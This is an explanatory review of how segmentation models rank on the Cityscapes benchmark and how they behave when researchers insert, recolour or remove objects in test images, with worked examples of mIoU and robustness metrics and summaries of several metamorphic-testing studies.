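# Benchmark accuracy and robustness to occlusion and object insertion in street-scene segmentation

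## Street-scene segmentation, its benchmarks, and what occlusion and insertion change

Semantic segmentation is the computer-vision task of assigning a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. Driver-assistance and automated-driving software uses it to locate the road and other road users in camera images. Researchers compare segmentation models on public benchmarks, which are collections of hand-labelled photographs. Cityscapes, one of the most widely used benchmarks for street scenes, ranks models by their accuracy on unaltered photographs taken in fair weather. Some scenes that occur on real streets are rare in such a collection, such as a bus half hidden by a van or a pedestrian in the middle of a lane. To test whether highly ranked models stay accurate on scenes like these, researchers cover parts of benchmark images or insert new objects into them.

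### From image to labels

A segmentation model takes in one colour image. For each pixel it computes a score for every class on a fixed list and assigns the class with the highest score. A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels and the benchmark evaluates 19 classes, so a single image yields roughly 40 million scores. A standard model must label every pixel, so even the pixels of an object outside the list get labels from it.

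The network's score for a pixel depends on the surrounding image as well as the pixel's own colour. A patch of flat grey could be road, wall or the side of a truck, and only its surroundings show which. The area of the image that can influence one pixel's label is the network's receptive field. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, mention several design techniques that enlarge it and improve accuracy. Because labels depend on surroundings, an edit in one corner of an image can change labels elsewhere.

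### How Cityscapes is built

Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) introduced the benchmark in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They recorded video from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them in Germany, between spring and fall, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. They chose 5,000 images from 27 of the cities for detailed labelling, which took more than an hour and a half per image. Of these, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation (checking a model during development) and 1,525 for testing. No city appears in more than one of the three sets. The organisers withhold the test labels, so research groups upload their predictions to a server that scores them. Another 20,000 images with coarser labels can also be used for training.

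Annotators worked with 30 classes, but the benchmark scores only 19 because most of the others are too rare. They marked regions with unclear content as "void", and void pixels count in neither training nor scoring. Cordts and colleagues found that two annotators who independently labelled the same 30 images agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% excluding void pixels.

The labels account for occlusion, meaning one thing hiding part of another from the camera. Annotators outlined the most distant objects first and laid the outlines of nearer ones over them, so each pixel carries the class of whatever is in front, and the model doesn't have to predict what is hidden. Cityscapes' *dataset overview* adds a rule that foreground objects have no holes, so a pedestrian visible through a car's windows is labelled as car. The finely labelled training and validation images average 7 people and nearly 12 vehicles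 each, often heavily overlapping. Training on Cityscapes therefore exposes every model to plenty of ordinary occlusion, but an altered image can add occlusion of an unusual kind or in an unusual place.

### Two scores that can disagree

Pixel accuracy is the share of scored pixels that get the right class. Cityscapes ranks models by a different number, mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class $c$,

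$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

where $TP_c$ counts the pixels of class $c$ that the model labelled correctly, $FP_c$ the pixels it wrongly labelled $c$, and $FN_c$ the pixels of $c$ to which it gave another label. The mIoU is the plain average over classes.

An invented image has 100 pixels, of which 90 are road, 6 car and 4 person. Model A gets the road and the car exactly right but labels the whole person as road. Model B finds both the car and the person but marks them too large, labeling 4 road pixels as car and 2 as person.

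| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 96/100 = 96% | 94/100 = 94% |
| IoU, road | 90/94 = 95.7% | 84/90 = 93.3% |
| IoU, car | 6/6 = 100% | 6/10 = 60% |
| IoU, person | 0/4 = 0% | 4/6 = 66.7% |
| mIoU | 65.2% | 73.3% |

Model A is 2 points ahead on pixel accuracy but 8 points behind on mIoU. The person class covers 4% of the pixels but counts for a third of the mIoU.

Even mIoU can obscure failures on individual images and small objects. Cityscapes adds up pixel counts over all 1,525 test images before dividing, so one disastrous image barely changes the result, and large, near objects dominate each class's score. Cordts and colleagues therefore also report a version that gives small objects more weight. Among the first entrants in 2016, the network Dilation10 led on ordinary IoU with 67.1%, just ahead of Adelaide at 66.4%, but Adelaide beat Dilation10 on the size-adjusted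 score by 46.7% to 42.0%.

### How close the leaders are

The top nine entries in the Cityscapes results table are within 0.6 points of each other in mIoU. GEELY-ATC-SEG, an anonymous submission, is first with 86.7%, followed by MeiTuan-BaseModel with 86.5% and LeapAI, AntGroup-AI-VisionAlgo and VLTSeg with 86.4% each. The other four score between 86.1% and 86.3%. *Semantic Prism* (2026), which adapts an image generator to segmentation, uses Cityscapes as its primary test, and Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite* still invites submissions, so the order can change.

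Gaps this small are weak evidence of which model is better. With 19 classes, a gain of 5.7 points on one class raises the mean by 0.3. GEELY-ATC-SEG leads VLTSeg by 0.3 overall, but it is 3.1 points better on walls, 2.7 better on trucks and 2 points worse on motorcycles. *Reload-Mamba* (2026), which proposes another segmentation network, warns that Cityscapes results are highly sensitive to image crop size, the training split, extra data and whether the model runs at several image scales. InternImage, one of the nine leading entries, scored 87.0% on the validation images and 86.1% on the test images, a larger gap than between first place and ninth.

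Imprecise outlines also account for some of the remaining errors. Cordts and colleagues shrank the correct labels by a factor of 16, enlarged them again and scored the result as if a model had produced it. It got 84.6%, so a system that recognised everything in the scene but blurred the edges and thin poles could still finish below the leaders.

The differences over a longer period are meaningful. FCN-8s, a widely used early network, scores 65.3% in the same table, 21 points below the top entry. Its IoU for road was already 97.4%, compared with 98.9% for GEELY-ATC-SEG, but its IoU for trucks was only 35.3%, compared with 86.9%. Much of the progress was in classes that cover few pixels, so it has little effect on pixel accuracy.

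The table lists public code for only one of the nine leading entries, InternImage, so outside researchers who want to run a model on altered images mostly have to use lower-ranked entries.

### What an inserted object does to an image

Object insertion means adding an object to an existing image, by pasting, rendering or generating it, and updating the ground-truth labels to match. It can affect a model's score in four ways, and one edit may involve all of them.

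An inserted object may hide part of another object. The correct label for the part still in view stays the same, but the model has less visual information for identifying it. In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) pasted cars and people from some Cityscapes images into others. In one example, an added person stands in front of a bus, and the tested model then labels the bus as a train.

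The inserted object also needs its own label. Woodlief and colleagues write its class over the old labels in the pixels it covers, so a model that misses the object gets those pixels wrong. The effect on pixel accuracy depends on the object's size. Their method accepts people whose outline measures as little as 50 pixels on its longer side. A figure that tall and 20 pixels wide covers at most 1,000 pixels, about 0.05% of the image, so a model could miss it with almost no effect on pixel accuracy. Insertion can also raise pixel accuracy without any improvement in the model, as when a car that the model labels correctly covers a stretch of fence that it had labelled wrongly.

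Inserting an object can also change the predicted labels of pixels that the edit leaves alone, on objects that the new one does not overlap, because their surroundings have changed. This effect bears most directly on the link between accuracy and robustness, since larger receptive fields helped make models more accurate. A larger receptive field might make a model more fragile by letting a single odd object disturb its labels across a large part of the scene. It might equally make the model more robust, because a model that draws on the whole street has more evidence that the half-hidden vehicle at the stop is a bus. We can't tell from the design of the networks which of these will happen.

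Finally, editing leaves traces that can distort test results. Woodlief and colleagues check that a pasted car roughly matches its new scene in brightness and perspective, but they do not add a shadow, and some of their cars are the wrong size or have a reflection that does not suit a cloudy day. A model may fail on such an image because of the editing but do well on a real street with a car in the same place. Artefacts can also make a test too easy. Blum and colleagues insert objects of classes that Cityscapes lacks and measure how well methods flag them as unfamiliar. They worried that a method might detect the pasting rather than the unfamiliar object, so they soften edges, adjust brightness and colour, and add blur. They also include real photographs of unexpected objects on the road as a check.

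Experiments differ in how much of each effect they produce. A grey rectangle over part of an image hides things without adding an object to label, while a car pasted onto empty road adds an object and hides only asphalt. Scoring three areas separately (the inserted object, the visible remainder of whatever it overlaps, and the rest of the image) would largely separate the first three effects. Artefacts can affect all three areas, and only a comparison with real photographs would reveal them.

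### Three meanings of "robust"

Researchers use "robustness" for at least three properties: high accuracy on altered images, a small drop from clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) to accuracy on altered ones, measured in percentage points, and few severe failures, regardless of average accuracy. Woodlief and colleagues use something close to the third, classifying drops in pixel accuracy of 1 to 5 points as moderate, 5 to 10 as significant and more than 10 as extreme.

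Suppose two models each label ten images before and after an edit. Model C has a clean accuracy of 96% on every image and loses 3 points on each after the edit. Model D has a clean accuracy of 92% on every image and loses 20 points on one image and none on the other nine.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96% | 92% |
| Accuracy on altered images | 93% | 90% |
| Average drop | 3 points | 2 points |
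| Images with a drop above 10 points | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Model C is more robust when judged by accuracy on altered images or by severe failures, but Model D is more robust when judged by average drop. If Model C instead lost 30 points on one image and nothing on the other nine, while Model D lost 2 points on every image, all the averages would stay the same, but Model C would now have the severe failure. These two cases cannot be told apart from averages alone.

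The drop in score is the easiest of the three measures to misread, because a model with a low score can't drop far. For example, Cordts and colleagues built a control that ignores the image and gives each pixel position its most frequent label in the training set. It scores about 10% mIoU. Inserting a car can't change its output, so its score changes only because the correct labels change, and it would look very stable if judged by its drop.

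The leaderboard ranks models by mIoU, while Woodlief and colleagues measure drops in pixel accuracy. Their finding that the two highest-ranked of their five models failed most often therefore compares rankings on one metric with failures on another.

The question is therefore whether models with higher clean mIoU also do better when all models are given the same altered images, as measured by accuracy on those images, the drop from clean accuracy and the number of severe failures. The ranking could hold on some of these measures and break down or reverse on others. The answer may also depend on which models are compared. FCN-8s and the current leaders differ by 21 points of clean mIoU, but the leaders differ from one another by little more than half a point, a gap so small that a different crop size could change even their clean ranking.

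## Inserting cars and people into real scenes: the test of five high-ranking models

In 2022, Woodlief and colleagues inserted cars and people into Cityscapes photographs and ran five high-ranking models on the altered images. The two models with the best Cityscapes scores failed most often, which is the most direct evidence that a higher benchmark score can go with more failures. All five models date from 2018 to 2021, and newer ones have since overtaken them on the leaderboard. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on current models.

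Woodlief and colleagues mainly wanted a cheaper way to find errors in the perception software of automated vehicles, rather than a comparison of models. Labelling new photographs by hand is slow, staging rare events on real roads is dangerous, and results from simulators may not carry over to real cameras. Their method, semSensFuzz, adapts fuzz testing, in which engineers feed a program many automatically varied inputs and look for the ones that break it.

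### How the edits work

An edit changes a photograph $I$ and makes the matching change to its hand-made label map $L$, giving a new pair $I'$ and $L'$. Nobody has to label the new image by hand, because its correct labels follow from $L$ and the edit. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which engineers use when they can't specify the correct output for a new input but know how the output should change.

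The base images came from the 3,475 Cityscapes photographs with public detailed labels, most of which belong to the benchmark's training set. Woodlief and colleagues first removed 42 photographs on which NVIDIA SemSeg, the highest-scoring of their five models, labelled less than 95% of pixels correctly. They wanted later errors to come from the edit rather than from an already difficult scene.

To add a car, the program picks a base photograph that contains road and then a random donor car from another photograph. It accepts only unoccluded donors whose outline measures at least 100 pixels on its longer side. Before pasting, it runs three checks on whether the car would look plausible in its new scene.

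One check compares the vanishing points of the two photographs, where parallel lines such as kerbs appear to meet. If photographs from similar cameras share a vanishing point, an object copied to the same pixel coordinates is at the same distance from the camera and keeps the right size. Exact matches are rare, so the program only requires both vanishing points to lie in the same quarter of the image. A quarter of a Cityscapes image is about 1,000 pixels wide and 500 high, so the points can be hundreds of pixels apart and still pass the check, and some pasted cars are much too small for their surroundings.

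The program also checks that the lower left corner of the rectangle around the car falls on road. It does not check whether the car overlaps other objects, and in one example a pasted car covers a person walking a dog. Woodlief and colleagues allowed overlaps deliberately, because objects that don't touch in the street often overlap in a photograph, and because banning overlaps would have ruled out many of the most interesting tests.

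The program compares the median brightness of the donor car with that of the area it would cover and rejects the car if they differ by more than about 2%. If a donor fails any check, the program tries another. It pastes a donor that passes every check into the base image at the same pixel coordinates the donor had in its own photograph. Adding a person works the same way, with the lower size limit of 50 pixels.

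A third kind of edit changes the colour of a car already in the picture. The program shifts the car's hue, which leaves dark windows almost unchanged. It darkens white cars first so that the new colour shows. The label map stays the same. Woodlief and colleagues also tried removing cars, but the filled-in patches had visible distortions, so they left removals out of the experiment.

Each model then labels the photograph before and after the edit. With $f$ for the model and $A$ for pixel accuracy in percent, the score for the edit is

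$$\text{drop} = A\big(f(I), L\big) - A\big(f(I'), L'\big)$$

Woodlief and colleagues treat drops below one percentage point as noise, because models nearly always mislabel a few pixels along the edges of objects. They call larger drops inconsistencies and sort them into the moderate, significant and extreme bands. For scale, they note that the bonnet of the recording car, visible at the bottom of every Cityscapes image, covers about 4.3% of the picture, so a significant drop means errors over a larger area.

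The one-point threshold suits a study of large errors. But one point is roughly 20,000 pixels, so a model could miss every small pedestrian the program added and the test would record no inconsistency.

### How often the models failed

The five models were the highest-scoring Cityscapes entries whose code and trained weights were both public. They ranked between 5th and 29th on the leaderboard at the time, so the test left out 24 of the top 29 entries, including the first four.

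| Model | Year | Leaderboard place | Cityscapes mIoU | Inconsistencies in 150,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 2020 | 5 | 85.4% | 211 |
| EfficientPS | 2021 | 17 | 84.2% | 477 |
| DecoupleSegNet | 2020 | 23 | 83.7% | more than 100 |
| SDCNet | 2018 | 26 | 83.5% | more than 100 |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 2019 | 29 | 83.3% | more than 100 |

Each model labelled the same 150,000 edited images: 50,000 with an added car, 50,000 with an added person and 50,000 with a recoloured car. Woodlief and colleagues counted 1,210 inconsistencies in these 750,000 runs, a rate of 0.16%. Only 884 of the edits (0.6%) caused an inconsistency in any model. Even EfficientPS lost a full point or more on only 0.32% of the edits.

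The three lower-ranked models had 522 inconsistencies in total, an average of 174 each. NVIDIA SemSeg and EfficientPS had the most overall and in each of the three severity bands. Woodlief and colleagues found that the number of significant and extreme cases was still rising after 150,000 tests, and was rising much faster for these two models than for the others.

Still, the failures do not simply follow the ranking, since the best-scoring model had fewer than half as many as the second best. Most of the contrast between high and low scorers comes from EfficientPS. Without it, the comparison is between NVIDIA SemSeg, with 211 inconsistencies, and three models that scored about two points lower and averaged 174, a difference of around 20%.

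### Which edits caused trouble

Adding a car caused inconsistencies in 0.35% of runs (877 cases), adding a person in 0.11% (280) and recolouring a car in 0.02% (53). Cars are larger than people, so they hide more of the scene and are more likely to cause a drop that exceeds the threshold. A per-pixel comparison might narrow the gap between cars and people, but Woodlief and colleagues do not report one.

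The recoloured cars are a partial control. Recolouring a car alters as many pixels as pasting it elsewhere, but it caused about a seventeenth as many inconsistencies. Digitally altering a large area is therefore not enough to disrupt these models' predictions. The control does not test the effect of other artefacts, because a recoloured car keeps its shadow, correct size and natural place in the street, while a pasted car may have none of these.

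The three failures that Woodlief and colleagues illustrate all come from EfficientPS, and in each one the added object partly hides a large vehicle. With a person added in front of a bus, the model labels the bus as a train, and accuracy falls by 1.37 points. With a car added in front of a train, it recognises only part of the train and gives the rest no class, which counts as an error, and accuracy falls by 5.25 points. The largest drop is 23.3 points, with a car added in front of a truck. The model labels part of the truck as building and gives the rest no class.

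These failures come more from occlusion than from insertion, since most of the lost pixels belong to the vehicle behind the inserted object. The errors would have different consequences for a driver, because a bus labelled as a train is still identified as a large vehicle, while a truck labelled as a building is identified as something that doesn't move. The drop doesn't capture this difference, as it reflects only the number of pixels involved. It is hard to judge how typical the three images are, because the published scores do not separate the inserted object from what it hides or from the rest of the scene. The threshold also favours cases like these, since few things other than a large, nearby vehicle can lose 20,000 pixels at once.

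The models mostly failed on different images. Because the 1,210 inconsistencies came from 884 edits, at most 326 edits can have affected more than one model. At least 558 edits, or 63%, affected exactly one model and left the other four within a point of their original scores. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the particular model and not from the image alone.

### Correcting for unrealistic images

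Some of the inconsistencies came from images that no camera could have taken, and Woodlief and colleagues count these inconsistencies as false positives. The three of them inspected every image that caused a drop of 5 points or more, plus a 10% sample of those with smaller drops. They rejected an image if any one of them objected, and the rejection rates were high and uneven.

| Model | Drop of 1 to 5 points | 5 to 10 points | More than 10 points |
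|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | no cases |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | no cases |

As a rough correction, applying the rate for small drops to each model's whole count leaves about 272 genuine inconsistencies for EfficientPS, 188 for NVIDIA SemSeg and an average of 111 for the other three. The overall rate falls from 0.16% to about 0.11%. The order stays the same, but EfficientPS now has about 1.4 times as many inconsistencies as NVIDIA SemSeg, down from 2.3 times. The gap between NVIDIA SemSeg and the lower-ranked models grows, because the reviewers accepted nearly all of NVIDIA SemSeg's smaller failures as genuine.

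EfficientPS's first place is fairly safe. Its rejection rates are similar in all three bands, so between 224 and 272 of its cases remain whatever the mix of severities. NVIDIA SemSeg's second place is less secure. Its 11% rejection rate comes from a sample of about 20 images, so the true rate could be from about 3% to a little over 30%. At 30% it would keep 148 cases, and HRNetV2+OCR could have about as many if its original count was close to 211. NVIDIA SemSeg would also keep fewer cases if a large share of its drops were above 5 points, where the reviewers rejected two thirds of its images.

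The reviewers looked at all 20 extreme drops, so the percentages for these are complete counts apart from rounding. Given that NVIDIA SemSeg had more than SDCNet, only two splits fit: 15 for EfficientPS, 4 for NVIDIA SemSeg and 1 for SDCNet, or 17, 2 and 1. Either way, 10 of the 20 remain after the review, with 7 or 8 from EfficientPS, 1 or 2 from NVIDIA SemSeg and 1 from SDCNet. EfficientPS therefore has most of the severest failures, while the highest-scoring model and the one in fourth place have almost the same number.

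The review was subjective, as Woodlief and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to automate it by training a classifier on more than 48,000 original and edited images. The classifier could tell edited images from originals, but not plausible edits from implausible ones. They also reviewed only images on which a model had failed. The 150,000 images therefore still include unrealistic ones on which no model failed, so the failure rate on realistic insertions alone could be higher or lower than the corrected figure.

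None of the pasted objects has a shadow, since adding one would require a detailed model of the scene and its light sources. The three reviewers could reject an image if the missing shadow was obvious, but a network may be sensitive to a missing shadow that they would overlook in a few seconds of viewing. The experiment can't rule out that higher-scoring networks rely more on shadows to locate cars, which would make them do worse on this test but not on real streets.

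### How much the comparison can support

The test used many images but only five models, and a pattern across five models can easily be due to chance. More edits would measure these five networks more precisely, but would not show whether high-scoring networks in general are more fragile. The models' scores span only 2.1 points of mIoU, and the bottom three are within 0.4 points of one another, so even their order on the benchmark means little. They also differ in architecture and training, and any of those differences could matter more than the score.

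The 150,000 tests are not independent either. They come from 3,433 photographs, with about 44 edits for each. A single photograph with a half-visible truck might produce several inconsistencies as different cars are inserted in front of it. The published counts do not include the number of photographs that the 884 harmful edits came from. If that number is small, the gap between two models might depend on a handful of scenes.

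The choice of base photographs slightly biases the comparison against NVIDIA SemSeg. Removing the images on which that model scored below 95% guaranteed it a high initial score, so its score could fall further. The test still included photographs on which only the other models initially scored poorly. The effect is probably small, since the filter removed only 1.2% of the images.

Woodlief and colleagues call the distribution of failures unexpected and suggest that the highest-performing systems "may be more brittle under certain conditions", though understanding why would require further analysis of each system. In their closing summary, they claim only that edits such as adding a car can uncover errors in leading systems. They also warn that a drop in pixel accuracy may not cause a failure in a vehicle, where other software acts on the labels, and that results might differ on other driving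 datasets.

That weaker claim is well supported. Even after the correction, hundreds of plausible edits made accurate models lose at least a point of accuracy, and some lost far more. The evidence for the claim about ranking comes from two models, and one of them accounts for most of the effect.

### Later tests that edit images

The test would be practical to repeat. Woodlief and colleagues published their code, and their program took about 0.6 seconds to add a car or a person. HRNetV2+OCR, the fastest of the five models, took another 0.6 seconds per image, so it could process all 150,000 images in about 25 hours. NVIDIA SemSeg, at 3.4 seconds per image, would take about six days. The most similar later studies changed the kind of edit, the kind of model or the dataset, and none of them tests whether the 2022 ranking result holds.

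Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, also used Cityscapes but distorted whole images instead of inserting objects. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most damaging distortions over many rounds, and limited how far the image quality could fall. The mIoU of the network DeepLabV3 fell to 6.4%. Random insertions almost never do such damage, so a failure rate depends as much on how the tester picks the alterations as on the model. The experiment tested only one network, so it can't show how rank relates to robustness. It does suggest that robustness to one kind of alteration may not carry over to another, because after retraining on standard adversarial attacks, which change pixels by small calculated amounts, the network still reached at most 10% on the distortions the genetic algorithm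 had found.

Image generators have made more natural insertions possible. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn German and Californian traffic rules into tests, such as adding a pedestrian and expecting the car to slow down. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then added the new object to the scene with suitable light and shadow. Six networks that predict steering and speed directly from camera images broke the expected rule in 9% to 28% of cases, depending on the network and the region. These rates are not comparable with the 0.16% for segmentation models, because a driving network fails if it does not react to the new object, while a segmentation model fails only if it mislabels a large area. The paper also does not relate the rates to how well the networks drive on unaltered video.

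Their results also show that better image generation doesn't eliminate false positives. Automatic checks accepted only 41% of the German test cases and 48% of the Californian ones, mostly because the requested change had not appeared properly in the picture. Fifteen licensed drivers then judged a sample of 118 accepted cases. They considered the predicted driving reasonable in about a third of the cases that the test counted as violations. This share is within the range Woodlief and colleagues found for small drops with simple cutting and pasting.

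Generated edits can also make the labels wrong, which matters for segmentation. In one example from Liang and colleagues, the image generator removed some trees while adding a group of pedestrians. A steering test can tolerate this, but in a segmentation test the label map would still include the trees, so a model that correctly labelled what was now visible would lose points. Cutting and pasting looks cruder, but the changed pixels are known exactly.

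Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, tackle this problem by confining each edit to a marked area, discarding poor images and leaving damaged regions out of the score. Their program can also move or resize an object and fill in the background behind it, which Woodlief and colleagues could not do convincingly in 2022. They tested 13 segmentation models on edited versions of Pascal and COCO, which, unlike Cityscapes, are not street-scene datasets. Some were recent open-vocabulary models, which accept class names as text instead of using a fixed list. These had stronger networks and far more training data than the older models, but were no more robust when objects changed size or position. This is evidence against the idea that stronger models automatically cope better with an altered scene, but it does not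 show them doing worse, as the 2022 counts suggested they did.

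## Transplanting and removing objects: how far predictions depend on the surroundings

Pasting a pedestrian into an image led EfficientPS to label a bus as a train. The pedestrian hid part of the bus and also changed its surroundings, and either change could have caused the error. The second possibility is called context reliance, in which a network learns which things usually appear together and uses some of them to identify others.

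To separate this effect from occlusion, researchers can insert an object where it doesn't overlap any others, or remove objects from the image. The three main studies of this kind date from 2018 and 2019. Two tested object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each detected object instead of labelling every pixel.

### Why a benchmark can reward context reliance

In ordinary photographs, an object's surroundings help models recognize it. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) measured this effect in 35 object recognition models. Replacing the natural background with a neutral one lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When the models saw only the background, about a quarter of their wrong guesses were still among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. Part of the drop in accuracy may occur because an object on a neutral background is itself an unusual picture.

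Cars in a street scene are evidence of where the road is, and the strip beside parked cars is probably sidewalk. The training and test photographs in Cityscapes show similar streets, most of them full of vehicles, so a network that uses cars to find the road will seldom score lower on the benchmark as a result.

Suppose Model E labels 98% of road pixels correctly on streets with cars but only 80% on empty streets, while Model F gets 97% on both. If 95% of the test images contain cars, and every image has the same amount of road, Model E scores 97.1% overall and Model F scores 97.0%. Model E ranks higher, although it is 17 points less accurate on empty streets. Whether real leaderboards favour models like E depends on how much real models rely on context, and on whether the more accurate ones rely on it more.

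### An elephant in a living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of a photograph and pasted it into a picture of a living room. Both images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled object classes. They moved the elephant to different places in the room and ran a leading detector on each version. In some places the detector missed the elephant entirely, and in one it reported a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book that the elephant did not touch, and changed the label of an untouched chair to couch.

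To find out how common this was, they slid objects across 29 photographs in steps of 5 pixels. For each position they paired the detector's boxes before and after the edit, allowing pairs only within the same class, and computed

$$S = \frac{\text{sum of the overlaps of paired boxes}}{\max(n_{\text{after}} - 1,\; n_{\text{before}})}$$

where $n$ is the number of boxes and the $-1$ allows for the inserted object's own box. A score of 1 means that every original box came back unchanged. They counted a position as affected if $S$ fell below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is lenient: if a room has five detected objects and two of them vanish while the others stay exactly the same, $S$ is 0.6 and the position doesn't count.

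| Positions included | $S$ below 0.3 | $S$ below 0.5 | $S$ below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| No original object more than 20% covered | 3.1% | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| No original object covered at all | 2.4% | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Most of the disturbance to predictions therefore occurred with occlusion. A smaller part remained when the new object covered nothing, and only this part is evidence that distant objects affect predictions.

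Rosenfeld and colleagues saw detection errors when they inserted an unlikely object into a scene, such as an elephant in a living room. They saw similar errors even when they copied an object to another place in its own photograph. After one such copy, the detector reported a cow's foot near a television as a remote control.

They think the main cause is interference between features, because a detector's description of an object also includes information from the pixels around it. In their example, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box made no difference, but blanking the non-cat pixels inside it as well changed the label to "cat". Random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". This is a single image, but it shows that both nearby and distant pixels can alter a label.

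Two of the other causes they propose would limit what the study implies for segmentation. One is that cutting and pasting leaves abrupt edges, which rarely occur in real photographs. The other is that detectors delete boxes that overlap a more confident box, so losing one box can restore another and start a chain of changes across the image. A network that only labels each pixel has no such step, so it may be less prone to changes far from the edit.

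### Error counts for eight detectors

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, tested the same effect more strictly. Their program, MetaOD, inserts an object only where it doesn't overlap an existing one. To avoid odd combinations, it inserts only objects of a class already in the scene, such as another bird beside three birds.

The program first cut 5,843 objects out of 1,000 COCO photographs and kept the largest 10% in each class, because small cut-outs are often blurred or incomplete. For each class in a background photograph, it picked the cut-out whose pixels most resembled the objects already there and resized it to their average size. It then placed it near an existing object.

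MetaOD compares the detector's output before and after the edit, ignoring the inserted object. It treats the original output as correct and reports an error unless the new output matches it, apart from small shifts in the boxes. It can therefore count a correction as an error, for example when a detector wrongly reports a dog in the original photograph and stops doing so after the edit. Wang and Su checked about 800 images by hand, and all the errors they found were objects that the detector stopped reporting or boxes that appeared where there was nothing.

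The study tested four commercial services and four public models on edited versions of 500 photographs. The table gives accuracy as mean average precision (mAP), the standard detection score, which rises when a model finds more objects and falls when it draws false boxes. mAP is not available for the commercial services.

| Detector | COCO mAP | Objects found per photograph | Images with an error | Error rate | Error rate, first insertions only |
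|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | – | 7.5 | 6,060 | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Google AutoML Vision | – | 3.6 | 2,738 | 14.7% | 11.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Vision | – | 4.0 | 2,494 | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| IBM Vision | – | 2.6 | 1,515 | 11.4% | 8.8% |
| SSD MobileNet | 21 | 4.8 | 3,460 | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| SSD Inception | 24 | 5.6 | 3,988 | 13.7% | 10.6% |
| RCNN ResNet | 32 | 13.8 | 7,442 | 10.5% | 8.4% |
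| RCNN Inception | 37 | 14.7 | 10,648 | 14.0% | 10.7% |

After an insertion caused an error, MetaOD moved the object towards the middle of the scene and added the new image to the total only if the error persisted. All the images added this way therefore count as errors. The last column corrects for this by leaving them out, which lowers the overall rate from 13.1% to 10.2%.

Among the four public models, the error rate shows no trend with accuracy, and the most and least accurate models have almost the same rate. The number of errors rises with accuracy, from 3,460 for SSD MobileNet to 10,648 for RCNN Inception, because MetaOD made ten test images for every object a detector found, and the more accurate detectors found more objects. RCNN Inception found three times as many objects per photograph as SSD MobileNet, and a change to any one of them counted as an error, so the chance that a given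 object was disturbed was probably lower for RCNN Inception.

Inserted objects also caused more errors when they were close to existing ones. In a pilot test on 50 photographs, inserting a bird near an existing object caused errors in 17% of images, compared with 10% for a bird in a random free spot.

### Removing cars from the street

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested segmentation directly, removing objects instead of adding them. They used the segmentation network UPerNet, trained on a 140-class version of ADE20K, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes. Its mIoU on that dataset was 37.7%.

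They erased one object at a time, using its hand-drawn outline with a small margin, and a second network filled the hole with plausible background. This is called inpainting. They left out objects that covered 30% of the image or more, because the inpainting network would have had to invent most of the picture. For each pair of classes they then computed the share of affected images:

$$AR(c_i, c_j) = \frac{\text{images where removing } c_j \text{ changes the IoU of } c_i \text{ by at least } \alpha}{\text{images containing both } c_i \text{ and } c_j}$$

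Here $\alpha$ is a fixed threshold, and the measure counts improvements as well as losses. Removing cars changed the score for road in 21% of images and the score for sidewalk in 22%. In one example, the network labelled part of the road as sidewalk once the car was gone. Removing a street sign could also disrupt the road labels, even far from the sign.

Some of the dependence was reasonable. Removing a plant changed the score for its pot in half the images, often because the network now labelled the pot as a trash can, which an empty pot resembles. Most of the changes were losses, but removal occasionally helped. The network labelled chairs and sofas more accurately with the armchairs gone.

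Inpainting can leave visible traces, so as a control, Shetty and colleagues flipped the object's outline horizontally and inpainted that area instead. This left the object in place and edited a patch of the same size elsewhere. The network's output was almost identical to its output on the original photograph. They also point out that only particular pairs of classes affected each other, whereas editing traces should have affected all classes. The control is persuasive, but they show it for only a few images. The flipped patch may also land on a wall or the sky, where poor inpainting would not blur the boundary between road and sidewalk.

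Unedited photographs avoid this problem. On 258 validation images with cars, UPerNet's IoU was 86% for road and 67% for sidewalk. On 149 images without cars, it was 68% for road and 40% for sidewalk. Streets without cars may be harder for other reasons, such as unpaved surfaces, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the missing cars. But a benchmark made up almost entirely of streets with cars would not reveal the gap.

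### Whether more accurate models rely more on context

None of the three early studies shows that more accurate models fail less often when objects are transplanted or removed. Rosenfeld and colleagues illustrate failures in five detectors with COCO scores from 21 to 43 but give no failure rate for each detector. In the MetaOD study, failure rates do not follow the models' accuracy, and Shetty and colleagues tested only one segmentation network.

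Shetty and colleagues compared classes within a single image classifier. They counted how often a class scored higher when its object was removed from the image than when the object was kept and another object that appeared with it was removed. The classifier's average precision for computer mice was 88%, yet it made this error in more than 90% of cases, apparently because it was recognising the desk equipment around the mouse. It was also accurate on zebras and giraffes but made few such errors on them. High accuracy can therefore occur with either heavy or light reliance on context, depending on how distinctive the object is.

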